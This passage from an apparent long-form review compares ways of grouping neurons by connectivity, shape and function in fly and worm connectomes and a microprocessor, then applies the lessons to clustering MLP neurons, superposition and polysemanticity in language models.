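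The figure for the whole brain is less secure. *Connectivity Is All You Need* gives an accuracy of 52% without labels, and Neuroscience News' *Identifying Neurons by Connectivity, Not Shape* repeats it. But according to a caption in the original paper, the program takes too long on the full brain, so the paper omits those results. Scoring NTAC against known types is also somewhat circular, at least in the central brain, because experts there typically group cells by shape and then refine the types using their connections.

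Missing connections cause errors too. In one restricted set of optic-lobe cells, NTAC confused several types that it could separate when it had more of the surrounding network. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* reports that connectivity methods such as NTAC have the same weakness when wiring is only partly reconstructed, and describes using cell shape to narrow down the candidate types before comparing connections. Anyone who clusters a few layers from a larger artificial network should expect similar errors, since many of the units' partners will be missing.

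When matching neurons by shape and by wiring gives different results, experts tend to prefer the wiring match. *Uncovering Sex Differences in the Drosophila Ventral Nerve Cord Through Connectome Alignment* matched neurons by each method, and a reviewer examined 300 cases in which the best matches differed. The reviewer preferred the wiring match in 62% of cases and the shape match in 7%, and found both equally plausible in most of the rest. A second reviewer examined 2,899 disagreements and chose the wiring match in about 75% and the shape match in about 22%.

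Somebody looking for communities would see groups like these as a fault. A stochastic block model, a common statistical tool for sorting nodes by their connections, assumes that every member of one group has the same probability of connecting to any member of another. The four pairs in the eight-cell diagram fit this assumption perfectly, though the cells within each pair aren't linked. Park, Feng and colleagues found in *Improved Community Detection using Stochastic Block Models* (2025) that block models also produce internally disconnected groups in real networks. They wrote a program that keeps splitting such groups until each one is well connected. This makes sense for finding communities, but it would break each of the four pairs into single cells.

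### Cells wired together

Kunin, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Modular Structure of the Drosophila Connectome*, searched for communities in the hemibrain, a connectome of a large part of one adult fly's brain. Their graph has 21,733 neurons. The weight of a link is the number of synapses between two neurons in both directions combined. The ordinary modularity score tends to produce a few large groups, so the team used a version that rewards density:

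$$Q_g = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_C\left(2m_C - \frac{K_C^2}{2m}\right)\rho_C^{\,\chi}.$$

For each community *C*, *m*_C is the link weight inside it, *K*_C is the total link weight of its members, and ρ_C is the average weight per possible link inside it. When χ is 0, the density term has no effect and the formula is the ordinary *Q*. Raising χ favours smaller, denser communities. The team found eight communities at χ = 0, 440 at 0.25 and 4,421 at 1. The small communities mostly lie inside the large ones, so the brain seems to have a rough hierarchy.

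Kunin and colleagues found that several of the eight communities match known structures. One community has 2,391 neurons, 97% of which have synapses in the fan-shaped body, a structure involved in navigation and arousal. It contains 90% of the neurons in the data with synapses there. At χ = 0.5 the fan-shaped body divides into seven layers, while anatomists had drawn nine. Another community joins the antennal lobe, the lateral horn and a neighbouring region into one pathway for smell. Ching and colleagues, who grouped neurons by the space they occupy, had found the antennal lobe and the lateral horn as separate clusters. Both results are reasonable, because the two structures are in different places but smell signals pass from one to the other.

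Lazar, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerating with FlyBrainLab the discovery of the functional logic*, also divided the hemibrain into eight groups. They used the Louvain algorithm, a fast method that searches for a high *Q*, as implemented in FlyBrainLab, a software platform for exploring fly circuits. After inspecting the neurons by eye, they matched six groups to known regions, including the antennal lobe, the mushroom body and the lateral horn. The other two mix neurons from the front and back of the brain or from its centre.

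Although the number is the same, the groups differ. Lazar and colleagues have separate groups for the antennal lobe and the lateral horn, and a single group for the central complex. Kunin and colleagues join the first two and divide the central complex, putting the fan-shaped body in one community and most of the rest with a visual pathway. Random variation in Kunin and colleagues' results is unlikely to explain the difference, because they ran their program 100 times and nearly all pairs of neurons were either always together or always apart. Weber-Langstaff, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *The Oviposition Inhibitory Neuron is a Potential Hub of Multi-Circuit Integration*, ran the same program 30 times on the 1,832 neurons that feed one neuron in the egg-laying circuit, and again got similar groupings, with an average overlap of 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. But even when a program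 gives consistent results, a different program or a different way of preparing the data can produce different groups.

Communities need not be compact regions. Grindrod, Lambiotte and Sahasrabuddhe (2024), in *Modularity, Hierarchical Flows and Symmetry of the Drosophila Connectome*, studied 32,272 neurons of the central brain with a program called Infomap. It models a walker who moves at random along the connections, following their direction, and searches for the shortest code that records the walker's route. Grouping neurons can shorten the code because neurons in different groups can share a label, just as streets in different towns can share a name. The group's own label is needed only when the walker moves to another group. The best groups are therefore sets of neurons in which the walker stays for a long time.

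Infomap found 67 modules. The team examined the 21 where the walker spends more than 1% of its time, which together contain 90% of the neurons. Many of these modules stretch across large parts of the brain. Their agreement with 21 clusters based only on position was 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Yet fifteen of the modules are roughly symmetric about the brain's midline and the other six form three mirror-image pairs, which shows that they are not arbitrary, since the program had no information about position. The hemibrain could not have shown this symmetry so fully because it covers mainly one side. The difference in coverage, the different scores and the use of directed connections may all help explain why the hemibrain's communities follow brain regions more closely.

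*Symmetry group factorization reveals the structure-function relation in the neural connectome* (2019) groups neurons of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* by symmetry. Neurons are symmetric if they can trade places without changing the wiring diagram, as A1 and A2 can in the eight-cell diagram. These groups matched the worm's known classes of neuron better than communities from the Louvain algorithm did. The algorithm typically grouped AVBR, a highly connected neuron that relays signals to motor neurons, with the motor neurons it connects to. That is a mistake if the aim is to separate relays from motor neurons, but it may be right for finding the cells that produce a movement together.

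### How far the groupings agree

In *Circuit analysis of the Drosophila brain using connectivity-based neuronal classification*, Mehta, Goldin and Ascoli (2023) compared several ways of grouping the same 19,902 neurons from female flies. The neurons came from FlyCircuit, the database that Ching and colleagues used. Its images do not show synapses, so the team estimated connections, treating one as more likely the more one neuron's output branches overlapped another's input branches. They used spectral embedding on the resulting graphs to obtain 54 wiring classes, which cover 78% of the neurons. They also made 54 classes from the neurons' shapes, ignoring position, and 54 from the regions each neuron passes through.

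To measure agreement, they asked how much knowing a neuron's class in one grouping, *X*, reduces the uncertainty about its class in another, *Y*:

$$\mathrm{NMI}_{X\to Y} = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}.$$

*H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about *Y* before *X* is known, and *I*(*X*;*Y*) is the amount by which knowing *X* reduces it. The ratio *I*(*X*;*Y*)/*H*(*Y*) is 0 if the groupings are unrelated and 1 if *X* completely determines *Y*. Between wiring and shape it was below 0.30, so grouping the same cells by wiring and by shape produces very different classes. Between wiring and location it was about 0.60, partly because the team inferred the connections from overlap in space.

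The weak link between wiring and shape seems to conflict with the high NBLAST scores inside Winding and colleagues' clusters. Position probably explains much of the difference, because it affects NBLAST scores but not Mehta and colleagues' measure of shape. If so, much of the apparent agreement between shape and wiring in the fly arises because neighbouring cells tend to have the same partners.

Mehta and colleagues also compared their wiring classes with communities that earlier researchers had found by maximising modularity. Knowing a neuron's wiring class removed 84% of the uncertainty about its community, but knowing its community removed only 43% of the uncertainty about its class. They attribute the difference to block models' ability to find more kinds of structure. A simpler explanation is that the wiring classes divide the neurons more finely. In the eight-cell diagram, knowing a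 cell's pair removes all the uncertainty about its set of four, while knowing its set leaves two possible pairs and so removes only half the uncertainty. The fly's 84% and 43% are not far from this, so most wiring classes probably each sit inside a single community.

This holds only for groups that share the same partners. If the senders form one group in the eight-cell diagram and the receivers another, you can't tell from a cell's group which set of four it belongs to, and the score is 0 in both directions.

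The hemibrain contains a real circuit much like the eight-cell diagram. Kunin and colleagues found a community made up mainly of 31 hΔK cells and 18 PFG cells, whose strong connections run almost entirely between the two types. At the finest setting, this community splits into smaller ones, each with one or two PFG cells and several hΔK cells. A search for types would instead put all 18 PFG cells together. The two searches agree on many of the ring neurons that help the fly keep track of its heading, because these neurons connect to every other cell of their own type and so form both a type and a community.

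### Groups within layers and across them

The eight-cell diagram is also a small layered network, with the A and C cells in one layer and the B and D cells in the next. As in the diagram, neurons in the same MLP layer of a transformer have no direct links to each other. They all read the residual stream before any of them has added to it, so their outputs affect only later layers. Groups of similar units can lie within a single layer, as the four pairs do, but communities in the graph of weights must therefore cross layers, as the two sets of four do.

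This follows from the formula for *Q*. A group confined to one layer contains no links, so it adds nothing to the share of link weight inside groups. It still adds to the share expected by chance, so it always lowers the score. Even if a layer contained hundreds of near-identical neurons, grouping them would lower the score. A low or negative *Q* is therefore not evidence against a grouping by similarity, which needs a different test.

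Comparing only kinds of partner divides the eight-cell diagram into its two layers, with all the senders in one group and all the receivers in the other. In a brain that might be a discovery, but the engineers who built an artificial network already know its layers. To learn anything new about such a network, researchers have to compare the particular units each unit connects to, or the strengths of those connections.

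A function with several steps, each using the result of the one before, has to involve more than one layer, so similar units within a layer could supply at most one step. A community could contain the whole sequence but might also include units that do other work. Some functional groups fit neither description. The six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an" are in six different layers, so a search within single layers would never group them. A search for communities would group them only if they were strongly linked to one another, and neurons can promote the same words without such links. To find such groups, researchers have to compare what units in different layers do.

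## Whether similar cells do the same thing: tests in brains and in a microprocessor

Grouping cells by structure helps to find functions only if cells with similar structure have similar functions. Ching and colleagues assumed this but did not test it. The fly's visual system allows a test, because other researchers have recorded from dozens of its cell types. A microprocessor allows a stricter test, because engineers know what every part is for.

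### Predicting activity from wiring

Some of the best evidence for the assumption comes from a simulation of the fly's motion-vision pathways by Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), described in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. The model has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. They took the connections from electron-microscope maps, which don't show how quickly a neuron responds or how strong a single synapse is. To estimate these values, they showed the model film clips and adjusted the values until a small decoding network could estimate the motion in the clips from the model's activity.

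In the model, all cells of one type have the same response speed and resting voltage, and all synapses from one type to another have the same strength. This leaves 734 unknown values, compared with well over a million in a model without the connectome. If cells of one type differed greatly in these properties, the model should have predicted their activity badly.

The wiring predicted the cells' activity well. The team trained 50 models with the same wiring, took the ten that did best at the task, and compared them with recordings from 26 earlier studies. Some visual cells respond more strongly when light increases and others when it decreases, and the median prediction was right for all 32 cell types whose preference is known. The models also identified the fly's main motion detectors, T4 cells for bright edges and T5 cells for dark ones, although they weren't trained on any recordings of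 neural activity.

The differences between types mattered. When the team pooled the types into three broad classes (excitatory, inhibitory and mixed), the predictions became about as poor as those of a model with random values. The evidence that cells within a type are alike is less direct. The model gives each of its 721 columns identical wiring, so it could not have revealed differences between cells of one type in different columns.

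### Inferring function from a cell's partners

Yin and Cardona (2026), in *Neural circuit function inference with LLMs*, tried to infer what each of the roughly 9,000 cell types in the fly brain does. For each type, their program gives a language model a list of the type's inputs and outputs, the strength and sign of these connections, and short descriptions of what the connected types are known to do. The program leaves out the type's own function if it is already known. The language model then proposes a function.

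Yin and Cardona tested the method on 488 types with known functions. They turned each proposed function and each published description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were. A proposal was usually closer to the description of its own type than to the average description of the other types, with a median gap of 0.088 on a scale where identical texts score 1. This is clearly better than chance, but it doesn't show how many proposals were correct. Yin and Cardona acknowledge that they didn't systematically check whether a high score means that two texts describe the same function.

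They also report that on 20 June 2026 the program described a visual neuron called LoVPN as responding to objects only when the other senses are quiet, and named a cell type that inhibits it. The next day, other researchers published experiments in which LoVPN became more active after they removed the fly's antennae. Silencing the inhibitory cell type that the program had named improved the flies' visual learning. This was the only suitable paper Yin and Cardona could find that was published after the language model's release, so this example is weak evidence of how often the method succeeds.

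Most of the useful information seems to come from the descriptions of what the partners do. When Yin and Cardona removed these descriptions and disguised the partners' names, 77% of the scores fell. When they disguised every name but kept the descriptions, the scores changed much less. The method therefore helps infer a cell's function from its connections when somebody has already studied the cells around it. Someone who clusters an unfamiliar network has no such descriptions.

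### Four kinds of motion detector

T4 cells show how a small structural difference can reverse what a cell responds to. The four subtypes prefer bright edges moving from front to back (T4a), from back to front (T4b), upward (T4c) or downward (T4d), but in most respects they are nearly identical. Drummond, Zhao and Borst (2025), in *Population Morphology Implies a Common Developmental Blueprint for Drosophila Motion Detectors*, examined 5,828 T4 and T5 dendrites, the branches that receive input. Their branching patterns did not consistently separate the subtypes, or even T4 from T5. Takemura, Nern and colleagues (2017), in *The comprehensive connectome of a neural substrate for 'ON' motion detection*, counted the synapses onto one T4 cell of each subtype from its two main input types, Mi1 and Tm3, and found totals of 116, 109, 113 and 104.

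The T4 subtypes differ in where their inputs come from in the visual field. Hörmann, Schilling and colleagues (2020), in *A combinatorial code of transcription factors specifies subtypes of visual motion-sensing neurons*, give a simplified example with three neighbouring columns. T4a receives input from an Mi4 cell in column 1, an Mi1 cell in column 2 and an Mi9 cell in column 3. T4b has the Mi9 input in column 1 and the Mi4 input in column 3.

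The order matters because the inputs work at different speeds. *A common directional tuning mechanism of Drosophila motion-sensing neurons* describes Mi1 as fast and Mi4 and Mi9 as slow. In Lappalainen and colleagues' model, the preference for one direction comes mainly from the timing of inhibition from Mi4:

1. If an edge moves from column 3 to column 1, it reaches T4a's Mi1 input before its Mi4 input. Mi1 excites the cell, and the inhibition arrives too late to prevent a response.
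2. If the edge moves from column 1 to column 3, it reaches the Mi4 input first. The delayed inhibition then arrives at about the same time as the excitation from Mi1 and largely cancels it.

In T4b the Mi4 input is on the other side, so the cell prefers the opposite direction.

How a clustering program compares inputs determines whether it would detect the difference. The table applies NTAC's measure, the Jaccard distance, to the simplified example, with one synapse from each input cell. The distance is 0 for identical inputs and 1 for inputs with nothing in common.

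| How the inputs are compared | T4a and T4b in the same columns | T4a and another T4a one column away |
|---|---|---|
| By cell type | 0 | 0 |
| By individual cell | 0.8 | 1 |
| By cell type and position relative to the middle input | 0.8 | 0 |

Comparing inputs by cell type merges cells that prefer opposite directions. Comparing individual input cells makes T4a look more similar to T4b than to its neighbour, because T4a and T4b share an Mi1 cell. Only the third comparison, which requires a map of the columns, groups the cells by preferred direction. Lappalainen and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since models with only the wiring between types predicted activity poorly.

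The choice of reference point matters too. Hörmann and colleagues point out that every T4 dendrite has Mi4 inputs near the base, Mi1 in the middle and Mi9 at the tip. The subtypes have identical wiring when it is measured from the base, although their dendrites point in different directions.

A coarse similarity threshold would put all four subtypes in one group. A researcher could correctly label this group a detector of moving bright edges, but its average activity would show little or no preferred direction, even though each cell has one. Including outputs in the comparison can help separate cells whose inputs look the same. Takemura and colleagues describe how each subtype sends its signals to its own layer of the lobula plate, and they found that T4 cells connect only to other T4 cells of the same subtype.

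Lappalainen and colleagues merged the subtypes in another sense, by giving all T4 cells the same response speed, resting voltage and synapse strengths. This did not harm the predictions, probably because each subtype kept its own wiring, which was enough to produce the four preferences.

### One cell type, hundreds of local circuits

Even cells that do the same thing need not work together. *Eye structure shapes neuron function in Drosophila motion vision* reports 779 Mi1 cells on one side of the brain. Like Mi4 cells, they occupy one column each, so two at opposite edges of the eye contribute to different local circuits. T4 cells also repeat across the visual field. *Visual processing in the fly, from photoreceptors to behavior* explains that their outputs keep the arrangement of the columns, so each layer of the lobula plate contains a map of motion in one direction.

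A group of similar cells therefore performs one step of a computation, repeated across the eye, while detecting motion at any one place takes a few cells of several types. Removing all the Mi1 cells would disrupt motion vision across the whole visual field, while removing every cell in a few neighbouring columns would disrupt it only in a small patch.

A transformer runs the same MLP neurons on every token, so a single neuron can do throughout a text what the fly needs hundreds of cells to do across its visual field. Two very similar neurons in the same layer are therefore unlikely to be copies that serve different positions, and researchers must look for another explanation of their similarity.

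### The same wiring with different activity

The fly models also show that wiring alone may not determine a cell's function. All 50 models had the same connectome and were trained on the same task, but T4c cells preferred upward motion in some, downward motion in others, and no direction in the rest. The models in which T4c preferred upward motion, as it does in real flies, had the lowest average error on the task, but the averages for the three groups were only about 1% apart. In the models in which T4c preferred downward motion, Mi4 and Mi9 had swapped their preferences for light and dark.

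A much smaller network can do the same. For example, a cell might receive one unit of input from each of two others. If it needs half a unit to become active, it responds when either input is active. If it needs one and a half units, it responds only when both are. A wiring diagram without the thresholds would be the same in both cases.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how much recording it takes to remove such ambiguity. They simulated a "teacher" network that stood in for a brain, gave a "student" network the same connectome but not the properties of the individual neurons, and trained the student to reproduce the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons. The student then predicted the activity of the remaining neurons well above chance, while students without the connectome failed to do so. The number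 of recordings needed depends on the complexity of the network's overall activity, not on its number of neurons. They also tested the approach on two networks based on real fly wiring, one for movement in the larva and one for the adult's sense of heading.

The same idea worked in Lappalainen and colleagues' models. When they kept only the models in which T4c preferred upward motion, those models also had the right preferences for Mi4 and Mi9. A few measurements of activity can therefore answer questions that the wiring leaves open, provided the wiring is accurate. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) compares nine wiring maps of the heading circuit, from four flies and several ways of processing the data. According to its title, differences between reconstructions can make trained models of the circuit fail.

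Artificial networks largely avoid this problem because researchers can read every weight and threshold exactly. Lappalainen and colleagues illustrated the value of this information with small artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. When they knew which neurons were connected but had to infer the connection strengths, the correlation between predicted and true activity was 0.85 in networks with 10% of the possible connections and 0.38 in networks with 80%. With even rough estimates of the strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density. Reducing an artificial network to a list of which units connect, or rounding small weights to zero, gives up some of this advantage.

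### Connected regions and joint activity

Researchers have also compared the wiring of the whole fly brain with its activity. Using recordings from eight flies whose neurons glow when active, they measured how closely the activity of each pair of brain regions rises and falls together (functional connectivity). They then compared this with the amount of wiring between the two regions (structural connectivity).

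The two measures agree less when the brain is divided into more regions. The correlation between them was 0.71 to 0.81 with about 50 regions, 0.60 to 0.67 with about 1,000, and 0.46 to 0.57 with about 10,000. Wiring therefore accounts for half to two-thirds of the variation in functional connectivity (the square of the correlation) with about 50 regions, but only about a fifth to a third with about 10,000. Some of the decline may come from noise and from differences between flies, since activity and wiring were measured in different animals.

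At 50 regions, the higher figure came from regions that the researchers defined by distance alone, and the lower one from regions they defined by clustering the wiring. Location may explain part of the agreement between wiring and activity, because nearby regions tend to be connected and the researchers blurred the recordings, which mixes the signals of neighbours. The match was weaker in regions whose output is more inhibitory. This problem could also affect graphs such as Filan's, which use the absolute value of each weight, so a strong link can join two units even if one suppresses the other.

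These correlations test whether connected regions are active together, so they are more relevant to communities than to groups of similar cells. Joint activity also doesn't show that regions share a function. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* notes that clustering the hemibrain recovered well-studied circuits, but it is unclear under what conditions those circuits carry out distinct computations.

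### A chip whose workings are known

Researchers rarely know enough about how a brain works to tell whether a method has found the right answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore applied neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an early Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped the connections of its 3,510 transistors, which act as electrical switches. A simulator built from this map can reproduce the state of every transistor while the chip runs a game.

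The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and sends signals that make other parts carry it out. Registers hold the numbers in use, and an arithmetic unit adds and subtracts them. Jonas and Kording hoped the methods would produce this kind of description.

They first removed transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two games. These transistors perform simple operations, such as part of an addition, that one game happened to need and another did not, so it would be a mistake to conclude that some of them were *Donkey Kong* transistors.

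Jonas and Kording suggest that the results would have been more meaningful if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Language models are easier to test this way because researchers can write prompts that call for one narrow ability, such as choosing a word to follow "an". Researchers can also remove a whole cluster, which Jonas and Kording did not do with groups of similar transistors.

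Measurements of activity were misleading too. A few transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, although none of those shown in the paper had a direct role in setting that brightness. Jonas and Kording also looked for patterns shared by many transistors, using a method that describes all the activity as a mixture of six signals. Some of these signals matched the chip's clock, since units can be active together just because they follow the same clock. Another matched the switch between reading and writing memory. These signals reflected real features of the chip but revealed little about how it processes information.

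The grouping by wiring comes from an earlier paper. Jonas and Kording (2015), in *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics*, developed a program that sorts cells into types and works out the number of types for itself. It extends the stochastic block model by taking distance into account. For two given types, the probability of a connection is

$$p = p_{\min} + \frac{p_{\max}-p_{\min}}{1+e^{(d-\mu)/\lambda}},$$

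where *d* is the distance between the cells, μ the distance at which the probability has fallen halfway from its maximum to its minimum, and λ a measure of how gradually it falls. The program estimates μ and λ separately for each pair of types.

The program takes the distance between cells into account because circuits can repeat, as they do in the fly's columns. In a test on 950 cells from a mouse retina, clustering by connections alone produced groups that each covered a small area. With distance included, the groups spread across the whole layer, as real cell types do. These groups roughly matched the main classes that anatomists recognise, but the program merged many of their 71 finer types. It also merged types in the roundworm *C. elegans*.

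On the chip, Jonas and Kording analysed one region, which contains the registers X, Y and S. The program found several groups that an engineer would recognise:

- transistors that work in time with the clock and hold stored values;
- two groups that mostly reverse a signal, turning on into off;
- transistors that control the arithmetic unit;
- transistors that control whether the registers read from or write to a shared set of wires, called a bus.

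This is an impressive result for a program that had only the transistors' wiring and positions. The transistors are all the same kind of device, so the program could not have sorted them by their physical properties. The chip resembles an MLP layer in this respect, because every neuron in the layer applies the same nonlinear function and the neurons differ in their weights.

But the groups do not explain how the chip works. The group that controls access to the bus serves all three registers, so it does not correspond to any one of them. The groups also don't show how the chip decodes an instruction or the order in which it carries out the steps. Jonas and Kording used the original circuit diagrams to find out what each group did. In the later paper, they conclude that the results fall far short of an understanding of the processor.

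That is partly because they searched for types, and a register needs transistors of several types. A search for communities might have recovered the registers as units, though someone would still have had to identify them.

The results from the chip and the fly suggest that two units probably perform the same operation on their inputs if they are alike in every respect that affects their responses. A researcher can then study one member of a group closely, predict what the others do, and test that prediction on a few of them. However, the similarity does not show what the operation is, and it gives no reason to think that the members contribute to the same task.

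## Choosing the units: neurons that take part in several functions

Jonas and Kording clustered transistors, the obvious units of a microprocessor. In a language model, researchers can cluster MLP neurons or attention heads, which are parts of the model itself, or they can train a second network that describes the model's activity as a combination of "features" and cluster those. The choice matters because most clustering programs put each unit into exactly one group, which necessarily misrepresents a unit that takes part in several functions.

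### Neurons, attention heads and learned features

Neurons are the most direct choice because researchers can read their weights exactly, record their activations and switch them off, all without training anything. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to things that seem unrelated, and for years many researchers doubted that neurons were worth studying one by one. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in 2023, even by its most generous measure.

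Llama-3.1-8B has only 1,024 attention heads, compared with 458,752 MLP neurons, so an investigator could test every head separately. Clustering only MLP neurons would also leave out every step that moves information between tokens. However, a head is a coarse unit. It outputs a list of numbers instead of a single activation, which leaves room for several functions. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* treats heads as polysemantic too.

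Learned features usually come from a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder. A sparse autoencoder converts a list of numbers from inside the model into a much longer list that is nearly all zeros, then reconstructs the original list from it. Each entry in the longer list is a feature. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features, in the hope that each feature will represent one concept. A transcoder works similarly but predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so its features can replace the layer's neurons.

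These features have drawbacks too, as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains. The reconstruction is imperfect, so part of the model's activity belongs to no feature. One concept may split into several features. Researchers also have to train a new set of features for each model, and retrain them to follow a model through its training. Attention needs transcoders of a different design. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) covers all of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by using separate transcoders for which tokens an attention head reads, what it copies from them, and the MLP layers.

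### Three features in two units

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. The idea took its present form in 2022, when researchers at Anthropic and Harvard studied it in toy models, networks small enough to examine completely.

Suppose a network has two units and has to record whether a text is in French, whether it is a recipe, and whether it is about football. It can give each feature its own pattern of activity across the two units:

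- French: (1, 0)
- recipe: (−0.5, 0.87)
- football: (−0.5, −0.87)

The three patterns, drawn as arrows in a plane, lie at 120 degrees to one another. To read a feature, a later part of the network multiplies each unit's activity by the matching number in the feature's pattern, adds the results, and sets a negative sum to zero. For a recipe in English, the recipe score is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, the French score is −0.5, and the football score is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. The two negative scores become zero, so the network has stored three features in two units without an error.

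This works only when the features rarely occur together. A recipe in French gives the activity (0.5, 0.87), so both features score only 0.5. If a text has all three features, the patterns cancel, leaving no activity.

Ablation shows what each unit contributes. The table gives the scores above zero for texts with one feature.

| Text | Both units working | First unit set to zero | Second unit set to zero |
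|---|---|---|---|
| French | French 1 | none | French 1 |
| Recipe | recipe 1 | recipe 0.75 | recipe 0.25, football 0.25 |
| Football | football 1 | football 0.75 | recipe 0.25, football 0.25 |

The first unit serves all three features. The second serves two, since without it the network can't distinguish recipes from football. No grouping that puts each unit in only one group is right. Putting both units in the same group makes that group cover everything the network does, while separating them makes recipes and football each depend on both groups.

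The units in this example can have negative activity. So can the neurons in many current models. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, describe how such a neuron works. If *g* and *u* are its two weighted sums of the residual stream, its activation is

$$a = \sigma(g)\,u.$$

The factor σ(*g*) is large only when *g* is large and positive. A strong activation therefore requires a positive *g*, and its sign is the sign of *u*. Different patterns in the stream produce positive and negative activations. The neuron adds its outgoing weights to the stream when its activation is positive and subtracts them when it is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski count each neuron as two units, one for each sign, which Cammarata calls the neuron's poles.

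A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. For example, a network could store two features in two units with the patterns (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The features don't interfere, but each unit serves both. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three such cases. Clustering has the same difficulty with this network as with one in superposition, so for clustering, the cause of polysemanticity matters less than how common it is.

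### The case for neurons

Several studies in 2026 argued that researchers had given up on neurons too soon. Arora and colleagues compared neurons with learned features on a narrow task in Llama 3.1 8B, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. After "The parents", for instance, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They measured this preference, *m*, as the difference between the model's scores for the two words. They then ranked the neurons by their estimated influence on *m*, kept the top ones, and fixed all other MLP neurons at their average activity. The result is a circuit *C*, and they scored it by

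$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where *M* is the whole model and ∅ the model with every neuron fixed at its average. If the preference is 4 in the whole model, 0 with every neuron fixed and 3.6 with the circuit, faithfulness is 0.9. About 200 neurons were enough to bring it close to 1. Fixing those neurons and leaving the others free removed nearly all of the preference. Circuits of sparse-autoencoder features needed to be about as large.

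Earlier comparisons favoured learned features partly because researchers represented neurons by the MLP layer's output, in which every number mixes contributions from all the layer's neurons. Circuits built from these outputs were about 100 times as large as circuits built from the neurons' activations. The activations are also the better choice for clustering.

The connections between the neurons are much less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 most influential neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 0.8. A program that looks for communities in such a graph has to process many links between relatively few nodes.

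Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons, picked 23 with informative descriptions, and sorted these into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing the activity of five of the six groups altered the model's top answer. This is good evidence that groups of neurons can carry out separate steps of a computation. It doesn't show that clustering would find such groups, because the researchers selected the neurons by hand and the groups match categories from an earlier study of learned features. The researchers say that 257 neurons are too many for a person to interpret easily, and that the field needs principled ways of clustering them.

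Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, made a much broader claim in October 2026. He estimates from preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He attributes most apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's original job extends to related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

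If this is right, putting each pole in one group would usually do little harm. But "one job" can be defined narrowly or broadly. Each step from "iy" to "do it yourself" makes sense, yet the two ends have nothing obvious in common. This resembles the fly data, where chains of similar neurons merged. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations he includes.

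Cammarata also disputes the original evidence for superposition. In 2020 he and his colleagues described an image model in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated neurons that detect dogs, as if the network were storing it for later use. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination. He presents all this as a working hypothesis, but Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report. The report also quotes Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

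Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, offered more systematic evidence in November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. For each neuron they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output, then clustered these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. Given descriptions they wrote of the neurons, a language model could tell text that activates a neuron from random text 95% of the time.

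Tigges and colleagues' descriptions of neurons work best for strong activations, and they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. For example, one neuron responds mostly to text about Colorado but occasionally to text about tornadoes. Their test of the descriptions is also limited, because it is easier to tell activating text from random text than from text on a closely related subject.

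The count of polysemantic neurons also depends on whether researchers look at what activates a neuron or at what it adds to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron has two unrelated functions if judged by its inputs, but only one if judged by its output. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

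In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) suggests, as a current belief, that superposition occurs mainly in the residual stream, because the stream has a greater need for compression (in Llama-3.1-8B, all the MLP neurons share 4,096 numbers) and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Linsefors adds that a method for splitting a model's weights into components found fewer active components than there are MLP neurons. Even if there is little superposition in neurons, some could still serve several functions for other reasons.

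### Computations that need many neurons

Tigges and colleagues tested whether a single prediction depends on a very large number of neurons, which could be true even if most neurons have one main function. They kept only the strongest 7.8% of activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%.

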